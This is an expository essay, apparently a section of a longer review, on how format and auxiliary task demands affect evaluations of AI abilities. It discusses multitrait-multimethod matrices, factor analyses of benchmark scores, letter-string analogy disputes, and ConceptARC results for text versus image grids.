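Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to check for shared requirements of this kind. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table. For AI models, the traits could be skills and the methods could be formats. Here are invented correlations for a group of models that took tests of rule-finding and counting, each as text and as images:

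| | Rules, text | Counting, text | Rules, image | Counting, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules, text** | (0.90) | | | |
| **Counting, text** | 0.60 | (0.88) | | |
| **Rules, image** | 0.40 | 0.20 | (0.86) | |
| **Counting, image** | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.65 | (0.89) |

The values in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how consistent each test is with itself. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains that they replace each test's correlation with itself, which would always be 1. A test with very inconsistent results would correlate weakly with everything, and the rest of its row would mean little.

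If the tests measured the intended skills, the two rule-finding tests would correlate strongly despite their different formats, and so would the two counting tests. In the invented table, these correlations are only 0.40 and 0.38, while tests that share a format but are meant to measure different skills correlate at 0.60 and 0.65. A model's score on rule-finding from images therefore predicts its score on counting from images better than its score on rule-finding from text. An evaluator who reported these scores as measures of rule-finding would mostly be reporting how well models handle each format.

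If the numbers were reversed, the table would be good evidence for two separate skills that don't depend much on format. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of one trait, and discriminant validity is the ability to distinguish that trait from others. Comparing text and image scores on a single skill can't test discriminant validity, because it includes no other skill to compare with.

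Statistical models can divide the scores in such a table into parts due to traits, methods and error, but in practice they often run into problems. Marsh and colleagues, in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, list the common ones, including calculations that fail to reach a solution and results that leave unclear what belongs to the trait and what to the method. The second problem would be especially troublesome with AI models, because locating cells in a picture is part of the method in a test of rule-finding but is the trait in a test of vision.

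### Looking for abilities in thousands of models

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, took 4,395 language models from a public leaderboard and analysed their scores on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of text problems that includes solving logic puzzles, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a similar factor and named it "artificial general ability".

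Kearns suspected that this factor was mostly a stand-in for model size, which predicts scores on many benchmarks. Statistical models from psychology don't account for size, because people have no equivalent of a parameter count. Kearns therefore let each capability depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters. The new model also let scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Its three main factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns interprets the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning steps and an intuitive grasp of meaning, and the third as reasoning that requires many steps.

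Kearns concludes that accounting for size shows that the general factor is an illusion, but the results don't support this because the comparison also introduced an S-shaped curve. A version with the curve but without size produced nearly the same factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve, not the allowance for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The three new factors also still rise with size.

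Kearns also left out each group of questions in turn and predicted how the models would do on it. The average squared error was 1.16 using the capabilities from Kearns's statistical model, 1.47 using those from a rival method, and 3.56 using model size alone. Predictions from size alone were worse than those from Kearns's capabilities on all 19 groups, so the capabilities contain useful information. But their advantage over the rival method's was not statistically significant, so prediction gives little reason to prefer Kearns's set of capabilities to another.

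Format does not appear as a factor in this analysis. Kearns points out that quirks of wording or layout can go into the error term, e in the equation above, instead of distorting the capabilities. The error term can absorb quirks peculiar to one group of questions, but not something that all the tasks share, and every question was in text and multiple-choice. If some models are better than others at multiple-choice questions in general, that difference will become part of the factors. One of the 19 groups tests knowledge of shapes by giving the model a drawing's computer code and asking what shape it would produce. If a model fails, we can't tell from the data whether it would have recognised the shape in a picture.

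### Rating each question's demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues address tasks that require several abilities by rating how much of each ability a question demands before looking at any model's answers. Their 18 scales cover abilities such as logical and spatial reasoning, several fields of knowledge, and sources of difficulty such as length. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more.

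In the 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written definitions and examples of each level. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people. To estimate one of a model's abilities, Zhou and colleagues took the questions on which no other demand was rated higher than the demand for that ability, plotted the model's success rate at each level of that demand, and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 on knowledge of natural science, based on 3,785 questions.

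Adding hundreds of difficult questions to the test would lower the model's average score, but it shouldn't change this number much because the model's success rate at each level would stay about the same.

The ratings also show that existing benchmarks are impure measures. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable use of nearly every other ability. Tests of reasoning about time instead covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could barely distinguish better models from worse ones.

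Zhou and colleagues then used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. They scored the predictions by how often a question the model got right received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over 15 models, the score was 0.84 on familiar kinds of questions, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the question text also scored 0.84 on familiar questions, but slightly lower on new tasks (0.79). The ratings evidently capture something about difficulty that carries over to new material.

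The scales only partly account for format. One, called unguessability, measures how hard it is to get the answer by chance, so it distinguishes multiple-choice questions from open ones. No scale distinguishes pictures from text, and the first version of the test contains only text. The scales for comprehension and expression cover ideas "in different formats or modalities", so each combines the demands of several formats. If the scales were applied to an ARC grid in two formats, it would also be unclear whose difficulty they measured, since people and o3 struggle with opposite formats.

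The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* points out that the way abilities are calculated also reintroduces task impurity. A model with ability 6 in mathematics but 1 in natural science will probably fail a question rated 4 for mathematics and 3 for science because it lacks the scientific knowledge. But since mathematics is the higher demand, the failure lowers the model's mathematics score, and the question is left out of its science score. The same would happen to a model that reasons well but reads a format badly, unless reading the format had its own scale and was the question's highest demand.

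### Whether a shared factor is a skill

Estimates based on correlations between models depend on which models the researcher includes. Kearns acknowledges that AI models may not form a statistical population, since developers tend to release the ones that test well and soon replace them. The models are also closely related. The leaderboard Kearns used listed 4,576 models but only 64 architectures, and when Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models from an earlier version, 591 of 3,862 remained. Comparisons of formats have used far fewer models, such as the 18 in *VISTA-Bench*. By contrast, Miyake and colleagues tested 137 students to estimate how three executive functions relate.

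Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem because they calculate each model's abilities from its own answers. They note that one factor analysis of AI models found three factors, while another published within months of it found a single general factor. Their estimates for a model don't change when new models come out. But the researchers have to decide in advance which abilities exist and how to recognise them in a question. With correlations, the data can at least contradict such a list, as happened with inhibition.

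Another objection is that models may do well on the same tests because of what their developers trained them on. If one company uses more and better data than another, its models may improve at both arithmetic and chess, even if the two tasks share no mechanism inside the model. A factor analysis would still find a shared factor. Kearns allowed for size, but training differs in other ways too. Zhou and colleagues rate how likely each question is to have appeared in public sources, which helps to detect memorised answers but not broader effects of training.

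A better reply uses Campbell and Fiske's table. Generally good training should raise all the correlations, so the evidence for a particular skill is how much more strongly its tests correlate with each other than with tests of other skills. This reply fails if the training data contain disproportionately many examples of one skill in several formats. For example, a developer who trained on thousands of ARC-style puzzles, both as digits and as pictures, would raise the same correlations that are supposed to show a general ability to find rules.

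Even a factor that appears reliably may not measure the skill it is named after. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake* makes this argument about the factor that Miyake and Friedman found in all nine of their tasks, and suggests that people may not differ in any ability specific to executive functions. *Executive Function and Academic Achievement in Primary School Children* cites a study of 9- to 12-year-olds in which researchers could no longer identify an inhibition factor after controlling for the children's processing speed. Speed in people could be like size in language models, a general resource that improves performance on almost everything.

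Miyake and Friedman can reply that their factor predicts behaviour outside the laboratory. People who score higher on it tend to have fewer problems such as substance use and conduct disorder, and their relative standing changes little between the ages of 17 and 23. Zhou and colleagues' success with new benchmarks supports their scales in a similar way. Such evidence shows that the estimates measure something real and useful, but a measure of general speed or size could pass the same test. To find out whether a factor corresponds to a distinct ability, researchers would have to change that ability and see which scores change, as in Zhang and colleagues' training experiment. Kearns also recommends intervening on the model's internal workings, because correlations between scores can't show what causes them.

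## The view that the most favourable format shows the skill

Even if no format isolates a skill completely, some may come much closer than others. Some researchers therefore judge a skill by the format in which a model does best. They would credit o3 with at least its score on grids of integers, however badly it did on pictures.

The argument relies on the distinction between performance and competence, which *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows from linguistics and developmental psychology. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists removed that obstacle by showing babies puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The babies looked longer at the floating objects, as if surprised. The puppet show is better evidence of what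 babies expect, because it requires little more than looking.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a skill is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this may be because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar. Firestone says this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

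### What can hide a skill

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) complain that AI researchers readily look for hidden causes when a model succeeds but take its failures at face value. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a competent model fail.

Millière and Rathkopf call a task demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the skill being tested. In one comparison they discuss, people did better than models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

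Models can also fail because they can't do enough computation before answering. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks". The question was the same each time, so the early mistake did not show that the model couldn't work out the answer.

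The third kind is interference between mechanisms. Small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) can develop a general method and still get new sums wrong, because answers they memorised earlier interfere with it. The errors disappear only when further training removes the memorised answers. There may be no input format that reveals such a competence, so even a model's best score can underestimate it.

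### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether task demands hurt weak models more than strong ones. They used 13 open models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

To test grammar, they used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the more demanding version, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatical and had it answer 1 or 2. In the other version, they asked no question. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each whole sentence, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and counted the model as correct if the grammatical sentence was more probable. They tested word prediction similarly,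 by measuring the probability of a passage's last word either directly or after a prompt asking what came next.

Two other tests compared producing an answer with choosing one from a list. One used puzzles made of digits, and the other used trick questions. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, how much does the coat cost? The tempting answer is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50.

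Models generally did better with the less demanding method, and the gap was larger for smaller models. This relationship with size was statistically significant for digit puzzles (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for trick questions. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points in its training. Its direct word predictions became good early and then levelled off, while its predictions in reply to a question improved more steadily.

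Hu and Frank suggest that larger models have more capacity to interpret a question or retain a result while processing the rest of a prompt. A small model may have learned which sentences are grammatical from predicting text, without having learned to answer questions about them. The grammar test supports this fairly well, because guessing would score 50% with either method. But the pattern was weak there, partly because two of the model families scored close to chance on the question at every size.

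The comparison between producing and choosing is less convincing, because choosing can require less of the skill. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 20%, a wrong answer on the list 10%, and a wrong answer that isn't on the list 50%. It will choose correctly from the list but usually produce a wrong answer without it. On the trick questions, the smallest models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but gave other, odd answers a much higher probability than both. They could score well without doing the reasoning the test was designed to measure.

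These base models are now mostly of historical interest, because the models people use today have been further trained to answer questions. But the gap between choosing and producing also appears in at least one later model. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) describes 69 word puzzles that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, never solved but OpenAI's o1 did. Shown one correct and one incorrect answer, DeepSeek-R1 picked the correct one for 66 of the 69. The paper infers that models have the necessary knowledge but fail to generate the answer. That may be so, but checking that a word fits a puzzle's conditions is much easier than thinking of the word, so the two-choice version leaves out the hardest part if the target skill is solving puzzles.

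### Does analogy include counting?

The best-known dispute about an auxiliary demand concerns letter-string analogies. In one such problem, *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, and the solver has to change *i j k l* in the same way. Most people answer *i j k m*. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most types of these problems. They concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy.

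Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) tested whether GPT-3 was reciting its training data instead. They shuffled the alphabet and used larger steps between letters, and GPT-3 did much worse. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) used 28 alphabets in which 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters had changed places, and two made of other symbols. Each problem came with its alphabet written out. Overall, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with shuffled letters and worse still with symbols.

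Lewis and Mitchell also checked that the models understood the new alphabets. In every alphabet they used, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99% of the time and the previous letter at least 93% of the time.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new problems require counting, which language models do badly. One shuffled alphabet begins *x y l k w b f z t n*. In it, *b f z t* might change to *b f z n*, and the solver has to change *p d i c* in the same way. If we replace each letter with its position, the problem becomes easy:

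```
6 7 8 9      →  6 7 8 10
21 22 23 24  →  21 22 23 25
```

The 25th letter of this alphabet is *s*, so the answer is *p d i s*.

GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of such problems. When Webb and colleagues let it write and run code, it did about as well as people. It wrote code to convert letters into positions, though they hadn't told it to. When they told it not to run code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code and not from other differences in the set-up. They also tested counting separately by asking GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in a shuffled alphabet. For letters no more than two places apart, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

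The 2024 preprint by Webb, Holyoak and Lu lists the errors GPT-4 made when using code on 120 problems, 20 of each type. Half the problems of each type involved steps of two letters instead of one.

| Type of change | Example in the ordinary alphabet | Errors out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the last letter with the next one | a b c d → a b c e | 1 |
| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d → a b c d | 2 |
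| Replace the first letter with the previous one | b c d e → a c d e | 4 |
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e | 9 |
| Sort the letters | a d c b e → a b c d e | 14 |
| Replace a letter that is out of place | a b c w e → a b c d e | 20 |

GPT-4's nine errors in extending a sequence fit the counting explanation well. All nine were on problems with steps of two letters, and in each case GPT-4 had not used code to measure the step. The only such problem it solved was one where it did use code this way.

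The last two rows fit less well, since GPT-4 could count with code and still made most of its errors in those rows. Many of these wrong answers followed a different but valid rule. For example, if *x k l y w* becomes *x y l k w*, the intended rule is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth gives the same result. People often make this kind of error too.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reject the premise that the problems require counting, since nobody has to know that *t* is the ninth letter to see that *n* comes after it. They add that the inventors of letter-string problems deliberately excluded arithmetic, such as the fact that *t* comes eleven letters after *i*, because they wanted to study general mechanisms of analogy. Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb and colleagues. They say people also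 have to keep track of how many steps to take, but this may not limit their performance, especially when they can look back at the alphabet.

The results on symbol alphabets don't fit the counting explanation well. Each alphabet had only ten symbols, and counting through ten items should be easier than counting through 26. GPT-4 also named the next and previous symbol correctly every time, yet it did worst on analogies in these alphabets. But Lewis and Mitchell used only 40 of these problems, and Webb and colleagues didn't try them with code.

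GPT-4 could apparently name the letter after *t*, but did poorly when asked how far *n* was from *t*. The two results come from different versions of GPT-4 and different prompts, so the comparison is rough. If the comparison holds, GPT-4 could apply the rule "take the next letter" once it had the rule, but often failed to recognise two letters as an example of it.

Whether noticing this belongs to analogical reasoning depends on how we define the skill. If the skill is applying a relation from one case to another, then locating letters in a strange alphabet is an auxiliary demand, and the version with code is the fairer test. If the skill includes discovering relations in unfamiliar material, then the shuffled alphabet makes the skill itself harder to exercise, and the code does part of the task being tested. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) takes the second position,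 attributing the models' failures to parts of analogy-making such as abstraction and re-representation (recasting a problem in more useful terms).

Webb and colleagues reply that GPT-4 did recast the problems, by choosing to turn letters into numbers. This is a good defence of GPT-4 with a code tool, but a weaker one of GPT-4 alone, which solved few of the problems even though it could presumably have written the numbers out. Millière and Rathkopf's two conditions can't settle the dispute. An experiment can show that having to count lowers performance, but whether counting is conceptually independent of analogy depends on what "analogy" means.

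GPT-4's failures are also a poor guide to newer models. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports scores of 83% to 91% on analogy questions from another test. However, *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) still describes the evidence as conflicting on whether models can extend analogies to new domains.

### When the best score is too high

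A model's best score is a minimum estimate of its skill only if the format doesn't supply part of the answer. Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse was reading people's expressions to learn when to stop. An evaluator who kept only the conditions in which Hans did best would have concluded that he could add.

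Lewis and Mitchell found a less obvious example when they gave GPT-4 a story and asked which of two others was more analogous to it. GPT-4 was right for all 18 stories when the correct option came first, but for only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% in both orders. If we took GPT-4's better result as its competence, we would conclude that it judges these analogies perfectly, when it probably just favoured the first option.

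Choosing the highest of many scores also exaggerates a skill through luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly in any format, and an evaluator tries ten formats with 100 new questions each. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 percentage points, and the highest of the ten scores will average nearly 58%. The evaluator can avoid this exaggeration by choosing the format with one set of questions and measuring the skill with another, but using separate sets won't remove clues built into the format.

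### When "auxiliary" becomes an excuse

The opposite danger is that a model's defenders can blame any failure on an auxiliary demand. Lewis and Mitchell also tested GPT-4 on grids of digits with one entry missing. GPT-4 scored 81% when the gap was in the bottom right corner, as in the original test, but 48% when it could be anywhere. People's scores rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was, and the task did not require counting through an alphabet. A model trained to continue text may plausibly have trouble filling a gap in the middle, but without a test, that explanation only protects the claim that GPT-4 can reason by analogy from counterevidence.

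An evaluator could test this explanation by having the model copy out the whole grid and fill in the gap as it goes. A return to about 81% would support the explanation, provided that the score didn't also improve in a control condition with the same amount of copying but no help with the gap. Webb and colleagues' reply on counting is persuasive partly because they measured the suspected demand separately, eased it, and checked that the improvement disappeared when GPT-4 couldn't use the remedy.

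Firestone also recommends putting machine-like constraints on people. Researchers could, for instance, let people study a shuffled alphabet and then hide it before showing the problem. If their scores collapsed, this would show that someone who is good at analogies can fail because of difficulty with the alphabet. Evaluators should say in advance what result would convince them that the skill is missing. Nim's failure to learn grammar was such a result for language in chimpanzees.

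Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct check is to look inside the model. *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025) reports that language models continue abstract patterns in three stages. Early layers convert tokens into abstract variables based on the relations between the tokens, middle layers predict the next variable, and later layers retrieve the token that variable stands for. If the first two stages worked and only the retrieval failed, this would be good evidence that the model had found the pattern.

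*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) applies a similar analysis to letter strings in two small models. In problems like *b c d* → *a c d*, a Gemma model that had seen two examples got the first letter right only 23.6% of the time, but the last letter every time. It may have identified which letter to change but been unable to step backwards through the alphabet, although a model that copied the string would also get the last letter right. The researchers ran the internal analysis only on problems that the models had solved, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

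## The view that a real skill survives a change of format

On a stricter view, a model that succeeds in one format but fails in others lacks the general skill, whereas people who judge a model by its best format attribute those failures to obstacles. Someone who understands the rule "fold the right half onto the left" can apply it to coloured squares, digits or letters, because the rule concerns only where the cells are and which are filled. If a model's success collapses when the format changes, the model probably relied on some feature of the original format.

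For changes of notation, we can state this requirement exactly. Let S(P) be a solver's answer to puzzle P, and let π replace each symbol with a different one throughout, for example every 0 with ! and every 1 with ?. If the puzzle's rule doesn't depend on the choice of symbols, a solver that uses the rule should satisfy

S(π(P)) = π(S(P)).

In other words, solving the translated puzzle should give the same result as solving the original and then translating the answer.

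Much of the support for this argument comes from evidence that AI systems take shortcuts. Odouard and Mitchell (2022) mention image classifiers that recognise cows by the landscape around them. Such a classifier scores well until a cow appears somewhere unusual. Odouard and Mitchell proposed testing understanding with sets of problems built around a concept, and they did this in ConceptARC, published with Arseny Moskvichev in 2023. It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle has three test grids, and evaluators usually count these as 480 separate problems. A solver that understands a concept should recognise it in all these variations.

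*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) extended the test to images, using 48 especially simple puzzles. GPT-4 solved 69% of them from text. GPT-4V, the version that accepted images, solved 25% at best, while people solved 95%. Mitchell et al. concluded that neither version had developed robust abstraction at a human level.

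### Grading the rule as well as the answer

By 2025, the best models could match people on the text version, but they still did very badly with images. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave all 480 problems to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as integers and as images, with one attempt at each. At medium reasoning effort, o3 fell from 77.1% on text to 5.6% on images, Gemini from 66.0% to 4.2%, and Claude from 60.2% to 5.2%. When the models could write and run Python code, o3's image score rose to 29.2%, probably because it could read the grids with image-processing software, but the other two stayed below 7%.

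The models also had to state the rule in words, and the researchers graded these rules by hand. They called a rule "intended" if it captured the concept behind the puzzle, "unintended" if it fit the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit the examples. One researcher graded each rule and a second reviewed the grade. When four researchers independently graded 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed about 85% of the time on average.

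With text input and Python, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was also about 27% for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is slightly too low because the graders couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. Excluding those rules raises it to about 9%, still far below o3's.

With images, the models often stated the right rule and then produced the wrong grid. Beger and colleagues therefore conclude that accuracy can overstate a model's competence on text and understate it on images. Counting the rules for correct and incorrect grids together gives this comparison, with Python allowed:

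| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Image scores understated how often each of the three models found the intended rule. Text scores overstated it for o3 and Gemini but not for Claude. Claude stated the intended rule in almost 30% of the text problems it got wrong, and these cases roughly cancelled out those where it produced a correct grid using another rule.

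The same calculation changes the result most for o3 without Python. It stated the intended rule for about 55% of problems from text and 30% from images, so its format gap shrinks from 71.5 points to about 24. Roughly half of the reduction comes from discounting shortcuts on text, and the other half from crediting o3 for rules it found in images but couldn't apply. An evaluator who applied the strict view to accuracy alone would have concluded that o3 lost almost all of its ability to find rules when given images, when it kept a good part of it.

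### A shortcut that needs digits

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Gemini, given the grids as text, produced a rule that sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the integer that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose a grid contains three shapes of equal size, one above another:

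| | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Top shape | red (2) | yellow (4) |
| Middle shape | yellow (4) | red (2) |
| Bottom shape | green (3) | green (3) |
| Intended rule keeps | yellow | red |
| Gemini's rule keeps | yellow | yellow |

In the example, the two lowest numbers happen to belong to the top and bottom shapes, so both rules work. In the test they don't, so only the intended rule gives the right answer. Nobody who saw only the colours would think of Gemini's rule, because red isn't less than yellow. The rule also violates the equation above, since assigning different numbers to the colours would change which shapes it removes.

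o3 made use of the numbers in a similar way. In a puzzle about "above and below", it picked out cells with "the largest non-zero colour", because the colour that mattered happened to have the higher number in both examples.

These cases are good evidence that some successes on text depended on the format. But models take shortcuts with images too. When o3 had access to Python, 30% of its correct grids from images came with unintended or incorrect rules, slightly more than from text. Some of these shortcuts may still have involved numbers, because o3 could use Python to turn the image into a grid of integers. Other shortcuts, such as recolouring each cell to match most of its neighbours instead of identifying whole objects, would work in any format.

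### Replacing the digits with symbols

Comparing digits with images changes a great deal at once. Beger and colleagues also ran a small experiment, reported in an appendix, that changed only the notation. They replaced the ten digits with ten symbols, so that 0 became !, 1 became ?, 2 became & and so on, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the public evaluation puzzles from the original ARC (now called ARC-AGI-1) and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. They ran each version twice:

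| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

Average accuracy fell by about 14 points on the first set and 8 on the second. Beger and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 has overfitted to the standard notation through training on ARC puzzles, and may also use numerical shortcuts.

There is independent evidence that models know this notation well. In its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize (2025) quotes Gemini 3 Deep Think describing a cell as "Green (3)" and a pattern as "Magenta (6)". These are ARC's official colours for those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize believes that such familiarity helps models but doesn't know how much. Developers also optimise notation. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a puzzle-solving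 system whose designers compared nine ways of writing the grids before choosing comma-separated values.

The symbol experiment is a cleaner test of the strict view than the image comparison, because it requires no vision and keeps the layout of the grid. But it doesn't show why accuracy fell. GPT-5.2 may have lost a numerical shortcut, or it may have found the rules as before and made more mistakes tracking unfamiliar symbols, as Webb and colleagues argued about shuffled alphabets. Grading its stated rules would help separate these explanations. Shuffling the digits among themselves would also help, because it would break the link with the official colours while keeping the symbols familiar.

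The size of the drop also matters. GPT-5.2 kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score with the new symbols. It doesn't satisfy the equation if every answer must match, but most of its success on those puzzles evidently didn't depend on digits.

### What else changed with the images

Having to answer in integers also made the image condition harder, because models could reuse the question's notation only when the question was in text. This can't be the only cause of the gap, at least in older models. Mitchell and colleagues let GPT-4V describe its answers in words because it translated grids into text so unreliably, but it still solved only 25% of the simplest puzzles. However, they counted a correct rule with a faulty description as a failure. Beger and colleagues found misread grid sizes, misplaced objects or confused colours in 49% of o3's image problems with Python and 77% of Gemini's.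 Long answers seem to be harder in both formats. On "clean up" puzzles, which require copying out most of the grid, o3 with Python scored 46.7% from text and 23.3% from images, compared with 89% for people. On counting puzzles, which often need only a single row or column, it scored 80% from text and 53.3% from images, compared with 61% for people.

A model may also state one rule and use another. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the grid that the model produced, and found that it did in over 90% of cases for every model and format. A match is stronger evidence that the model used its stated rule when the grid is wrong than when it is correct, because few rules would lead to the same mistake. In the invented example above, both rules keep the yellow shape, so a model could state either one, use the other, and still pass the check.

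### Whether people meet the same standard

People saw the ConceptARC puzzles only as images, so nobody knows how well they would do if given the puzzles as integers, or whether they would take the same shortcuts as the models. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that they were challenging the assumption that high accuracy on the text version shows humanlike abstraction. That is a fair answer to people who made this claim for AI models, but it doesn't settle whether a sharp drop in accuracy in a new format shows that a skill is missing, because people's accuracy might drop too.

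Psychologists have long found that a problem's format greatly affects how hard people find it. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, call this the representational effect. Their simplest example is that 73 × 27 is easier than LXXIII × XXVII, although the numbers are the same. A more thoroughly studied case is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three poles, one at a time, with rules about where each disc may go. Researchers have disguised this puzzle in many ways while keeping its possible positions and moves the same. In 1985, Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon reported that their hardest version was up to 16 times as difficult as the easiest.

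Zhang and Norman explain such differences by how many of the rules the objects physically enforce. With discs stacked on poles, the player doesn't have to remember that only the end disc can move, because it blocks the others. With discs loose on a table, the player has to remember this rule. The first format therefore demands less memory, even though the two puzzles have the same logical structure.

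A defender of the strict view can reply that people can usually work around an unfamiliar format. Someone who can't multiply Roman numerals directly can convert them to 73 and 27, multiply, and convert the result back. This suggests a more reasonable standard, under which a skill is general if the solver can apply it to a new format given enough time and a way to translate. o3 partly meets this standard, since its image score rose from 5.6% to 29.2% when it could use Python.

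Sometimes people's skills don't survive a change of format. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) compared schoolchildren in India with children who worked in markets. It found that nearly all of the 1,436 market children, who came from Kolkata and Delhi, did complex calculations effectively at work. The schoolchildren were more accurate on simple abstract problems, but only 1% of them could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children solved. Esther Duflo, an economist who worked on the study, told MIT News that schoolchildren do worse when a problem becomes concrete, and that for market children "it's the opposite".

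A child who sells vegetables and gives correct change can clearly do some arithmetic, but "arithmetic" is too broad a name for a skill the child can't use in the classroom. The same reasoning supports a moderate version of the strict view, in which o3's failures with images don't cancel its successes with text but do limit how generally we can describe the skill behind them. The comparison is imperfect because the market problem also required children to combine several operations, so the format wasn't the only difference.

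### One format, different answers

A model's answers can vary even when the format stays the same, and any comparison of two formats should account for this. Beger and colleagues gave each model the same 48 text problems three times. The rule the model stated received the same grade all three times on only 54% to 56% of the problems, depending on the model. Some of the differences between a model's rules for text and its rules for images would therefore have appeared without any change of format.

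Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, looked at this inconsistency in much more detail. They wrote software that generates new puzzles for ConceptARC's 16 concepts, and used it to build ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 puzzles. Each has three examples and ten test grids that follow the same rule. They checked every puzzle by hand and gave them as text to eight open reasoning models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%.

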